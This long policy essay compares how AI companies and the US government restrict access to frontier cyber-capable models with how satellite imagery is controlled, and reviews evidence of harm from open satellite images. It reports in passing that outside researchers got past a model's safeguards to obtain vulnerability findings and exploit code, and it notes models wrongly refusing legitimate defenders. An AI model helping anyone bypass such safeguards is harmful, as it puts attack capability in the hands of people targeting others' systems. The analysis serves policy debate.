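The main political objection to these programmes is that they let two companies influence who succeeds in the security business. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that security firms, which used to compete mostly on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two large sellers of security products, were among the first Glasswing partners. A smaller rival without Mythos Preview had to find flaws with a weaker model or by hand.

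The companies also have a financial interest in these decisions. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI was also letting only a handful of partners use Astra's most advanced security abilities. This does not mean OpenAI chose them for their spending, and under its rules a purchase does not guarantee access. But a company that both sells a scarce product and decides who deserves it has a conflict of interest that a public body would not have.

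Anthropic says the restriction is meant to be temporary. In April it suggested that an independent body, with members from government and business, might be the ideal place for this work in the medium term. In June it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. By December it had widened access a great deal but was still making the decisions itself, with the US government involved at the top tier.

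Small defenders benefited most from the October changes. A freelance researcher can now apply for Defense Access and hope for an answer within two days, although nobody can join on a free plan. The higher tiers remain closed to individuals. A one-person business that tests clients' systems by attacking them with permission can't get Red Team Access, and it needs further approval to use Defense Access for its clients.

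A foreign defender, such as a water company, may be refused access because of laws it had no part in writing. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that somebody could compel the applicant to share access. This concern is reasonable, since a government could order a local firm to hand over its account. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, both in the US and abroad.

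The complaint about unpublished criteria was stronger in April than in December. Anthropic chose the first Glasswing partners without an open application process, but its current rules list the documents each kind of applicant needs. Meeting a listed requirement still does not guarantee approval, and the company may withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The October page also listed general reasons for refusal, such as work for military or police customers, but a later version left those reasons out.

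Keeping some checks private helps exclude impostors, because an attacker who knows exactly what reviewers look for can prepare a convincing application. But this doesn't justify withholding the reason for a refusal from a genuine applicant. Neither company's published rules describe an appeal to anyone outside the team that refused the application. Anthropic advises people to reapply after seven days with stronger evidence, which helps only if they can guess what was missing.

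Vetted users run into mistaken refusals too. Axios reported in August that the leading models were refusing a large share of many defenders' requests. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might flag legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that other customers were frustrated when OpenAI released Astra to Daybreak users first, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and promised wider access soon.

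Independent researchers who study the models themselves fit these schemes least well. The companies ask applicants what software they defend, but someone who wants to know whether Mythos is safe may not defend any. Anthropic has still given "employee-like access" to outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to government testing institutes in the United States and Britain. These arrangements produce better tests than an ordinary account would allow. But the companies choose their private evaluators, and they may not want to invite the researchers most likely to find embarrassing faults.

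### How this differs from checking satellite buyers

A satellite company learns a lot about a customer's purpose from an order, because the customer has to name a place. A request for daily images of one airbase reveals more than a request for images of an entire wheat-growing region. In the Iran war, Vantor's limits depended on both the customer and the place, while Planet judged requests by urgency and public interest. But when someone asks an AI model to find flaws in a program, the request looks much the same whether they maintain the program or plan to attack it, so the AI company relies more heavily on who the sender is.

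An AI company can keep monitoring how someone uses its model after approving them, but a satellite company can't see what a buyer does with an image. A vetted Mythos user could still pass on a working attack method from an answer, but not the ability to produce more.

The two industries also treat military customers differently. American satellite companies have often sold their best images to the US government while giving everyone else lower-resolution images or none, so military buyers were the most likely to keep their access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because those customers might use a defensive tool to attack. Satellite limits are usually meant to keep information from the other side in a war, while Anthropic's rule is also meant to guard against misuse by approved customers.

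Each system leaves out harmless users that the other might serve. The satellite limits of 2026 shut out newspapers, aid groups and researchers who needed images of a particular place and had no military customer to vouch for them. A newspaper has little need for Red Team Access, but a small hospital, a town council or a new testing firm may need a strong model and lack the staff or records to qualify. Such users might get help from a security company instead. Anthropic now accepts applications from firms that do the work for clients, but not yet for products that let clients instruct the model themselves.

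Harmful users also get past the two systems in different ways. If one satellite company refuses a buyer, the buyer may find a reseller or a foreign supplier. An attacker can steal an approved AI account or work for an approved firm. Passwords that expire within a week and physical security keys make theft harder, and Red Team Access requires background checks on staff. But these measures don't stop a trusted employee who decides to misuse the model.

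An attacker may not need approval. Anthropic's public models will look for flaws in a user's own source code, and anyone can download an open-source program and claim to have written it. Other attackers will wait for a good enough open-weight model, which identity checks can't keep from them.

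## What happens when a government tells an AI company to restrict access?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who may use their strongest models, but the US government can overrule them. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two models it had released three days earlier, and the company switched both off for everyone. Officials also set up a voluntary review of unreleased models that summer. By December, they had reportedly asked AI companies to pause some research.

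### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of vetted organisations. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the letter as a directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

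Accounts differ on who lost access because the order covered fewer people than the shutdown did. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the government barred only foreigners, meaning people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents. But according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users, including Americans. Anthropic's other models remained available.

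| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce bars foreigners from both; Anthropic disables them for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce allows some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

Fable 5 was unavailable for a little over 18 days, which Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, gave as two weeks and Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, gave as three. Mythos 5 came back sooner for what Lutnick called "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). These were major US firms and government agencies, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Foreign partners waited longer,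 and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over their access on 30 June, when the legal controls were already gone.

### Why the government acted

In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of this concern. The company later explained that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

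The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused a government request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he described the bypass as enabling a "cyber weapon". Anthropic called the findings minor. Its tests showed that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code.

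If those tests were right, the marginal risk was close to zero, because an attacker refused by Fable could have used one of the other models. Anthropic ran the tests itself and wanted access restored, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter within two days. Anthropic also says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, agreed that the old and new safeguards were extremely strong. The government has not published evidence for its side, but Amazon's researchers had little reason to exaggerate the problem, since Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic.

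The ban on foreigners also fitted the problem badly. An American criminal can use a bypass of the safeguards as easily as a foreign spy can, but the ban would have stopped only the spy, and only if he gave his real nationality. It also covered every user in allied countries and some of the employees Anthropic might have needed to repair the safeguards.

### Was it legal?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. The government can send one without first publishing a rule and inviting comments. Just Security notes that the government has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the other power Lutnick cited, which allows controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

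According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the regulation Lutnick cited applies to military intelligence users from a set list of countries, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. A harder question is whether using a model online counts as exporting it. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as an export to that person's country, only if the technology is "released". Someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

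The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can collect huge numbers of answers and use them to train its own model, so access gives away part of the technology. According to the law review essay, this argument would probably fail because the same rules do not treat handing over a finished computer program as a release, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

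Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the order had a plausible legal basis, partly because individual answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build hacking tools. But the order named the models and did not single out any kind of answer. Rozenshtein has since joined Anthropic, according to the biography with Lawfare's *Scaling Laws*, though the article was more favorable to the government's legal case than the law review was. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

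The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in federal court on 23 June, and the government withdrew it a week later. A short-lived order can do a lot of damage before a court can decide whether it was lawful.

### The terms of restoration

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time and sends blocked requests to an older model. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the settlement left users with a slightly less useful product.

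The company also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It would report serious bypasses quickly and supply staff and computing time for government tests. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick gave such commitments as the reason for lifting the controls, and the department reserved the right to reimpose them if Anthropic fell short or circumstances changed, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). Spencer Fane called the outcome a ceasefire. Anthropic had made some of these promises before June, but it now risked another shutdown if it broke them.

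### The voluntary review of "covered models"

Ten days before the order, Donald Trump had signed an executive order that took a much gentler approach. He had been due to sign an earlier version on 21 May but dropped it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that even that draft disclaimed any mandatory authority.

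*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The tests also set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, decides whether a model is covered.

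A developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can offer the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to any other trusted partner, and work with officials to choose those partners. This is all voluntary. The order says that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. It also gives nobody a right they could enforce in court.

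Coverage therefore depends on what a model can do, which avoids the weakness of California's computation threshold. But outsiders cannot check the result, because the tests are secret and the government shares its assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The order did not require the rest of the scheme to be secret, yet the White House finalised the framework in August and had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

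Press reports revealed some details of the plan, including that it would exempt lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that large companies had read the rules, while open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview. A coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the government to publish the rules. A small developer cannot easily prepare for a review, or decide whether to volunteer for one, without knowing what it involves.

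### The case for and against the review

The lobbying firm BGR called the voluntary framework a "workable starting point" that adds no new mandates, though it expected some objections to the 30-day period. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, gives a practical reason for choosing the NSA, arguing that no other federal agency has the skills and staff to test the strongest models for these dangers. Publishing the tests could show attackers which abilities worry the government most and let developers train models to pass them. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. Small defenders like these have trouble qualifying for the companies' own programmes.

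Critics object to who makes the decision and how little of it the public can see. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that an intelligence agency makes the final decision, rather than a civilian regulator such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, contrasts the classified tests with the EU AI Act's public criteria.

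After the June order, Louise Marie Hurel, a researcher at the London defence and security think tank RUSI, argued in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that decisions about who may use these models are moving from open politics into national security, where fewer people take part and they disclose less. Hurel accepts that some security concerns are real and that governments may need early access. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to a model, but under published legal powers.

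Hurel expects this shift to cause several kinds of harm. Each company negotiates its own terms with Washington, so a company that is already in trouble has little power to refuse. Being a trusted partner may also help a company win government contracts, which gives it a commercial reason to accept. Allied governments see that they can lose access to a model overnight and turn to domestic models or Chinese open-weight ones. Hurel also asks whether a review needs at least 30 days or whether that is just the period the parties could agree on.

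This criticism is strongest on the unpublished rules. The government can reasonably keep its test questions secret, but it could still publish how the review works and how long it may take. It is less clear that the review itself pushes other countries away, since letting the US government preview a model does not stop anyone abroad from using it later. The June order did stop people abroad from using a model, but it relied on a different law.

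In practice the government has gone beyond examining models and has restricted access to them. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, the administration blocked an expansion of Anthropic's Project Glasswing on 30 April, before the executive order. OpenAI later limited its preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. VandeHei reported in December that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several, "like a secret regulatory regime". If that report is accurate, the government is doing informally much of what the executive order says it does not authorise.

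### The cryptography request

In December, it became public that the government had also made requests about research. VandeHei reported that since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling officials that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, and it was unclear whether all of them did. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the results.

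The New York Times had reported a similar request on 3 December. According to Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the NSA wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to stop the research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. At that point, neither the NSA nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied the request.

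Two days later the companies issued a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on its website. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported these to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". The statement announced no pause. But according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. 吕's *OpenAI与Anthropic就密码学领域最新进展发表联合声明* (2026) reported that they were also strengthening the safeguards on their advanced models.

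Withholding the findings is better justified here than in most cases, because defenders can use the time to switch to newer "post-quantum" encryption, which rests on different mathematics and which the companies say is unaffected. Both companies plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027. Switching won't protect messages already intercepted and stored if their older encryption turns out to be weak.

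A pause in the research is harder to justify than keeping the results private. The weaknesses already exist, and the companies noted that other countries have laboratories too. If a foreign laboratory finds the weaknesses first, defenders lose the warning that American research would have given them. A pause might still make sense if officials doubted that the companies could protect the results from theft, which seems to have been one of their concerns.

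Secrecy also left the public with confusing advice. On 2 December the NSA, speaking for itself, called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, while three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Both can be true, but a bank that does not know which algorithms are affected cannot tell which of its systems to fix first.

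### How these interventions compare with the satellite ones

| | Legal basis | Publicity | Time limit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order to Anthropic | Export control law | Private letter; Anthropic announced it that day | No published end date; lasted 18 days | No published route; one company sued |
| Review of covered models | Executive order; developers volunteer | Public order, secret tests, rules still unpublished in September | Up to 30 days of early access | No enforceable rights |
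| Cryptography request | None known | Press reports; companies confirmed only that they consulted the government | None known | No official decision to appeal against |
| Shutter control order | Satellite licence | No duty to announce it | "Shortest period necessary", with no maximum | No listed appeal; a lawsuit is possible |
| 2026 request to Planet | The company's consent | Planet told its customers | End of the conflict | No official decision to appeal against |

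The June order had fewer internal checks than a shutter control order. The Commerce Secretary can normally defend a satellite company by arguing against a shutter control order beforehand, but he issued the June order himself. Satellite companies also know from their licences that an order may come and must be ready to carry it out. Anthropic had made no such preparations, so an order to bar foreigners ended access for everyone.

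How visible an intervention is depends mostly on when it happens. Millions of people notice when a model disappears, just as customers notice missing images of a war. When the government delays a model before its release, most of its potential users do not know it exists. The cryptography discussions stayed secret for months. A government therefore has more opportunity for hidden influence over an AI company than over a satellite company.

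### What a well-made emergency power would need

Anthropic opposed the June order but supports giving the government legal power to block unsafe releases. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power, based on third-party assessments and with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein wanted Congress to set the standards.

On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a list of questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence supported the order, whether other models had the same ability, and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first. They also asked what would end the restriction and who would decide. A good law would answer most of these questions before an emergency.

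A government should decide whether to restrict access based on what an attacker gains by bypassing a model's safeguards. Anthropic has proposed scoring each bypass by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the bypass in the Amazon report would have scored very low on the first measure. But Anthropic is drafting this scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, which have an interest in keeping AI products on sale, so a public body should set the score at which the government may act. That body should also test rival models the same way, or the first company reported will suffer for a weakness its rivals share.

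An order should also be one the company can carry out. If a new filter would solve the problem, officials should have to consider it before ordering a shutdown, just as they must consider blurring or delaying a satellite image before stopping its collection. Companies could practise limiting a model to vetted defenders at short notice. In June, organisations that used Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software lost access along with everyone else, and some got it back only after two weeks.

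Unless an attack is under way, the developer should see the evidence and have a day or two to respond. The order could then lapse after 14 days unless a cabinet secretary renewed it with written reasons. That limit is much shorter than the one-year conditions on satellite licences, but two weeks was enough in June for the government to approve partial access, and open-weight models may catch up within months. The government should announce the order and its legal basis at once. A judge cleared to see secret evidence could review the rest within the 14 days.

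The government would have to restrict an open-weight model before its release, because nobody can recall the model afterward. Before release, the evidence of danger is weakest and the public is least likely to notice the restriction.

### Should governments have this power?

Speed is one argument for letting a government order restrictions. If attackers are using a model to break into hospitals, the government cannot wait months for a new law or an ordinary lawsuit. The developer may act on its own, but it loses money while its best product is offline and has an incentive to believe its safeguards are good enough. An order can also work if the model is closed, at least until a rival offers the same ability. The US government already claimed this power in June, using a law that may not cover it. A clear statute would give companies and users protection they lacked then.

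The main argument against this power is that officials could use it to punish a company they dislike. Earlier in 2026, the administration had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models from other companies. The order may not have been revenge, since the Amazon report was real, but outsiders could not tell, and a power that officials can use in secret will raise that suspicion.

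A second drawback is that customers cannot rely on a product that may become unavailable within 90 minutes. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported concern among developers and their customers about further intervention. Foreign customers have the most reason to leave, and each one that moves to a Chinese model makes the next order less effective. Strict limits on the government's power to restrict access would reduce this problem, but a hospital in Germany would still depend on decisions in Washington.

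Officials have bought satellite images or asked companies to withhold them instead of using shutter control. A new power to restrict access to AI models could also go unused but still make requests more effective, because a company that knows an order may follow has more reason to agree. The law would therefore need to cover requests as well. For example, it could require agencies to report to Congress each time they ask a developer to delay a model or stop a line of research, and to publish the request after a fixed period.

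## How much harm has open access to satellite images done?

Governments restrict images and models because they expect open access to help attackers. Several attackers are known to have had satellite images, but no public evidence shows that an attack depended on images anyone could download or buy. The most serious claims of harm come from the Iran war of 2026. Many of them concern a satellite Iran controlled or images from Russia's military, and rules on open access would not have covered either.

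### RAND's test of public maps

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies hurriedly removed maps and databases from their websites. The government's mapping agency sponsored a study of whether public geographic data helped terrorists. RAND, an American research institute, published the results as *Mapping the Risks* in 2004. The study covered maps, satellite images, coordinates and written descriptions of places.

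RAND's targeting experts first modelled attacks on infrastructure, military bases and cultural sites to work out what attackers need to know. To choose a target, an attacker needs to know roughly where it is and why it matters, which is usually easy to find out. Planning the attack requires details such as the internal layout, weak points and guards' routines, which public sources rarely give.

Other researchers searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 offices and programmes that published geographic data. They then picked the 629 datasets from these sources that seemed most likely to contain sensitive details, so their results probably overstate the risk from federal data as a whole.

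| RAND's judgement | Datasets | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly relevant, at first glance | 493 | 78.4% |
| Potentially useful to an attacker | 36 | 5.7% |
| Potentially useful and hard to get elsewhere | 4 | 0.6% |
| Critical, so that the attack could not happen without it | 0 | 0% |

RAND's data specialists made the first judgement before they consulted the targeting experts. An official relying on similar first impressions would flag about 14 datasets for every useful one. The agencies' own removals were similarly broad. RAND identified 39 datasets that agencies had taken offline or locked since 2001. These included the four that were both useful and hard to replace, but none of the other 35 seemed significant.

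To judge whether the data were hard to get elsewhere, the researchers looked for sources outside the federal government and found more than 300. For an oil platform off Santa Barbara, these included a nautical chart, a county map and a scuba diver's website that described the local currents.

RAND recommended that officials ask three questions in order. Is the information useful for choosing a target or planning an attack? Can an attacker easily get it elsewhere? If it is both useful and hard to replace, would the security benefit of restricting it outweigh what everyone else would lose? A federal inventory of toxic chemical releases was of little use to attackers and had many substitutes, so there was no need to restrict it. People who live near chemical plants also have good reason to read it.

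The first two questions amount to an early test of marginal risk. The third adds what the public loses when access is restricted. RAND could describe that loss but not calculate it, because nobody had an accepted way to value public access.

The study has limits. RAND's own staff made the rankings, and they did not examine what an attacker could learn by combining datasets. They also assumed that many attackers could visit or watch their targets. RAND wrote that it could not rule out some special benefit to attackers, but the title of its press release, *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004), omits that caution.

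In 2005 the Federal Geographic Data Committee, which coordinates the US government's mapping, issued guidelines based on much the same three questions. No survey of similar size seems to have followed, so the main way to check RAND's findings is to look at what later attackers did.

### Basra and Mumbai

In January 2007, British troops in Basra, Iraq, raided insurgents' homes and found printouts from Google Earth. British army intelligence sources said insurgents were using such images to pinpoint attacks on British bases (OODA Loop, 2007). The printouts are good evidence of intent, but they don't show that the attacks became more accurate. People living in Basra could also watch the bases from nearby.

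Ogle Earth's *Did Google censor Basra imagery?* (2007) argued that removing the images from Google Earth would not make the troops safe, because foreign companies could sell the same images to anyone. That is true of a determined buyer, but buying them costs money and leaves a record, so removing the free images might still have hindered a small group.

The best-documented case is the attack on Mumbai in November 2008, when ten gunmen from the Pakistani group Lashkar-e-Taiba killed 166 people. The city's chief police investigator, Rakesh Maria, said the attackers had studied its layout on Google Earth, according to CBS News' *Mumbai Attackers More Tech Savvy Than Cops*. Wax (2008) reported that they also carried CDs of high-resolution satellite images.

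The attackers also had better sources than satellite images. David Headley, an American recruit whom ProPublica describes as a protégé of the attack's planner, Sajid Mir, later admitted in a US court to scouting and filming targets in Mumbai on several trips. A satellite image shows the streets around a hotel, but Headley could film the entrances and the lobby. In RAND's terms, the satellite images were useful but probably not critical. An Indian security expert told Wax that the attack would have been impossible without technology, but the attackers also used satellite navigation and mobile phones.

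### What Iran used in 2026

Iran's attacks on American bases are a harder test of RAND's conclusions. A country that fires missiles from hundreds of kilometres away needs to know its targets' exact coordinates and, afterwards, what it hit. Satellite images help with both. The table separates the claims about where Iran got its information.

| Claimed source | Who makes the claim | Public evidence | Open to anyone? |
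|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese-built satellite that Iran bought | Financial Times | Leaked Iranian documents | No |
| Chinese suppliers, before the 17 July strike | US officials | None released | Unknown |
| Images posted by a Chinese AI company | US officials | The posts, but not Iran's use of them | Yes |
| Russian satellites | Ukrainian and US officials | Reported satellite passes | No |
| Labels on Google Maps | Nobody has shown that Iran used them | Labels on buildings that Iran hit | Yes |

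The evidence is strongest for the satellite that Iran bought. The Irish Times' *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases* (2026), a reprint of the Financial Times investigation, describes documents in which Iran's Revolutionary Guards agreed in September 2024 to pay about $36.6 million for control of the satellite. Each pixel in its images covers ground about half a metre wide, compared with about 5 metres for the Guards' best earlier satellite, so the new one gave them about 100 times as many pixels of the same area.

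The Chinese satellite's records show that it photographed Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia on 13, 14 and 15 March 2026. On 14 March, Donald Trump confirmed that Iran had hit American planes there. The dates are consistent with using the images both to choose targets and to check the damage. Beijing dismissed the account as untrue, according to Arab News' *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases, FT reports* (2026).

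No limit on who American companies could sell to would have stopped Iran from using this satellite. But the purchase suggests that Iran could not get everything it wanted from open sources, since it would otherwise have had little reason to pay so much. Free images on online maps are often months or years old, so they show where a runway is but not which planes are parked beside it today.

In their most serious claim, American officials linked Chinese satellite images to Iran's strike on an air base in Jordan on 17 July, which killed three soldiers. *U.S. Links Chinese Satellite Imagery to Iranian Strike That Killed Three Troops* (Bergengruen, Holliday and Seth, 2026) reports that they called it the clearest evidence yet that Chinese support for Iran had led to the deaths of US troops. The officials did not name the suppliers or accuse the Chinese government of direct involvement, and Beijing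 demanded proof. Ynet's *Iran obtained Chinese satellite images before deadly strike on US troops* (2026) adds that analysts thought the images were probably only part of Iran's intelligence, since it also had its own satellites, human agents and Russian help.

If an ordinary commercial supplier sold those images, the strike would be the most serious known harm linked to the image market. It would still be weak evidence about American access rules, because those rules do not apply to Chinese companies.

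The claim of harm that comes closest to involving openly published images concerns MizarVision, a Chinese company that uses AI to label aircraft and air defences in satellite images and has posted some of the results online. Army Recognition's *Iran Uses Chinese AI Satellite Imagery to Target U.S. Military Bases* (2026) cited an ABC report that US defence intelligence believed Iran was using the labelled images to choose targets. But The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026) found that American officials and experts disagreed about whether US adversaries used such tools.

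Some of MizarVision's pictures seemed to come from Vantor and Airbus, although Vantor said it sold nothing to Chinese entities. Planet said it had checked and found that MizarVision's wartime images did not come from Planet satellites. If Western images did reach MizarVision, a reseller or a public website may have supplied them.

In May the United States imposed sanctions on MizarVision and two Chinese satellite companies, The Earth Eye and Chang Guang. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2026) accuses MizarVision only of publishing images of American military activity. It accuses The Earth Eye, which built the satellite Iran bought, of supplying Iran with images, and Chang Guang of taking images to meet Iranian requests. It gives no evidence for these accusations. China in Space's *U.S. Sanctions Three Chinese Space Firms Over Alleged Iran Ties* called the accusations against MizarVision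 and Chang Guang vague, and suggested that the two were really sanctioned because they kept sharing images while American companies withheld theirs. That would explain the action against MizarVision better than it would explain the specific charge against Chang Guang.

The claims about Russia come partly from Ukraine, which has an interest in making them. Ukrainian intelligence counted at least 24 Russian satellite surveys across 11 countries, according to Ynet's *Russian satellites helped Iran target US and regional sites* (2026). In July, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that Iran received such images both before and after its strikes, CBS News reported in *Zelenskyy accuses Russia of assisting Iran with satellite imagery of U.S. bases*. American sources had told CBS News something similar about Russian intelligence six days into the war.

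CNN added that 14 Russian spy satellites had passed over a base in Saudi Arabia two days before a March attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *CNN Reveals*. That number means little unless we know how many pass over on an ordinary day.

Online maps may also have helped Iran. In *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran*, written for Bellingcat, Vandermeersch (2026) examined four bases. At Camp Buehring in Kuwait, Google Maps labelled the main headquarters, a gym and a self-help facility, and Iran destroyed all three. User reviews indicated when the gym was busiest. RAND had found this kind of detail scarce in 2004, before millions of people began adding labels and reviews to online maps.

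But nobody has shown that Iran used the labels. Suppose a base has 300 buildings, 30 of them labelled, and missiles hit 20. Even if Iran had never seen the labels, the missiles would hit about two labelled buildings by chance. The number would probably be higher because people tend to label important buildings, which Iran would want to hit anyway. A better test would compare how often missiles hit labelled and unlabelled headquarters and barracks. The American military had also published a photograph of soldiers outside the Buehring headquarters, so it could reduce some of the risk by checking what its staff post.

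### What the same images have revealed

Open and purchasable images have also let people document things that governments wanted to hide. In 2020, Megha Rajagopalan, Alison Killing and Christo Buschek of BuzzFeed News looked for places in Xinjiang that the Chinese map service Baidu had blanked out, and checked them against satellite images from other suppliers. They identified more than 260 compounds built since 2017 that looked like fortified detention camps. Former detainees had already described the camps, but no witness could have shown how many there were.

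In April 2022, images from Maxar showed more than 200 new graves at Manhush, near the Ukrainian city of Mariupol. Russian forces held the area, so independent investigators could not go there. In 2021, Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth, researchers at a Californian institute, had used Planet's images to find about 120 missile silos under construction in a Chinese desert. American intelligence agencies probably knew about the silos, but the discovery let people outside government debate China's nuclear build-up with evidence of their own.

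Satellite images also help with disaster relief, where nobody is trying to hide anything. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, satellite companies released new images of Port-au-Prince, and hundreds of volunteers used them to draw street maps for rescue teams. Such benefits are in addition to the economic value of free archives such as Landsat's.

The details that may help an attacker can also help an investigator. When an airstrike hit an emergency medical base in the Iranian city of Shiraz and killed 20 people, New Lines Magazine used OpenStreetMap, a map that anyone can edit, to identify a military site less than 200 m away. An Airbus image on Google Maps showed armoured vehicles there in April 2025. Footage from the day after the strike showed the military site undamaged. If the map's editors had removed every military label, reporters would have found it harder to identify another possible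 target.

### Why the balance is hard to measure

The known cases undercount misuse, because a group that downloads an image anonymously and destroys its computers leaves no record. Investigators learned about Basra and Mumbai because they seized printouts or equipment. The known cases also don't show whatever good the restrictions have done, since a group that gives up on an attack because it can't find a good image leaves no record either.

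The record of misuse can also overstate the harm that a restriction could prevent, because attackers may have substitutes. When police find a satellite image on an attacker's laptop, the attack is counted as misuse even if a road map or a scout would have served as well. Defenders can also adapt. When reporters asked about adversaries helping Iran with intelligence, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that "ultimately we move things around", The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Moving things may protect aircraft, but it can't protect a headquarters building.

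Governments may also exaggerate the danger of images that embarrass them. In the Washington Post investigation of damaged American bases, experts said the military had underestimated Iran's ability to choose and hit targets and had left some bases under-protected (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). An official who wanted to avoid that criticism would have a motive to call the images dangerous. But officials with good evidence may be unable to publish it without exposing a spy or an intercepted message, so a true claim of harm can look as weak as an invented one.

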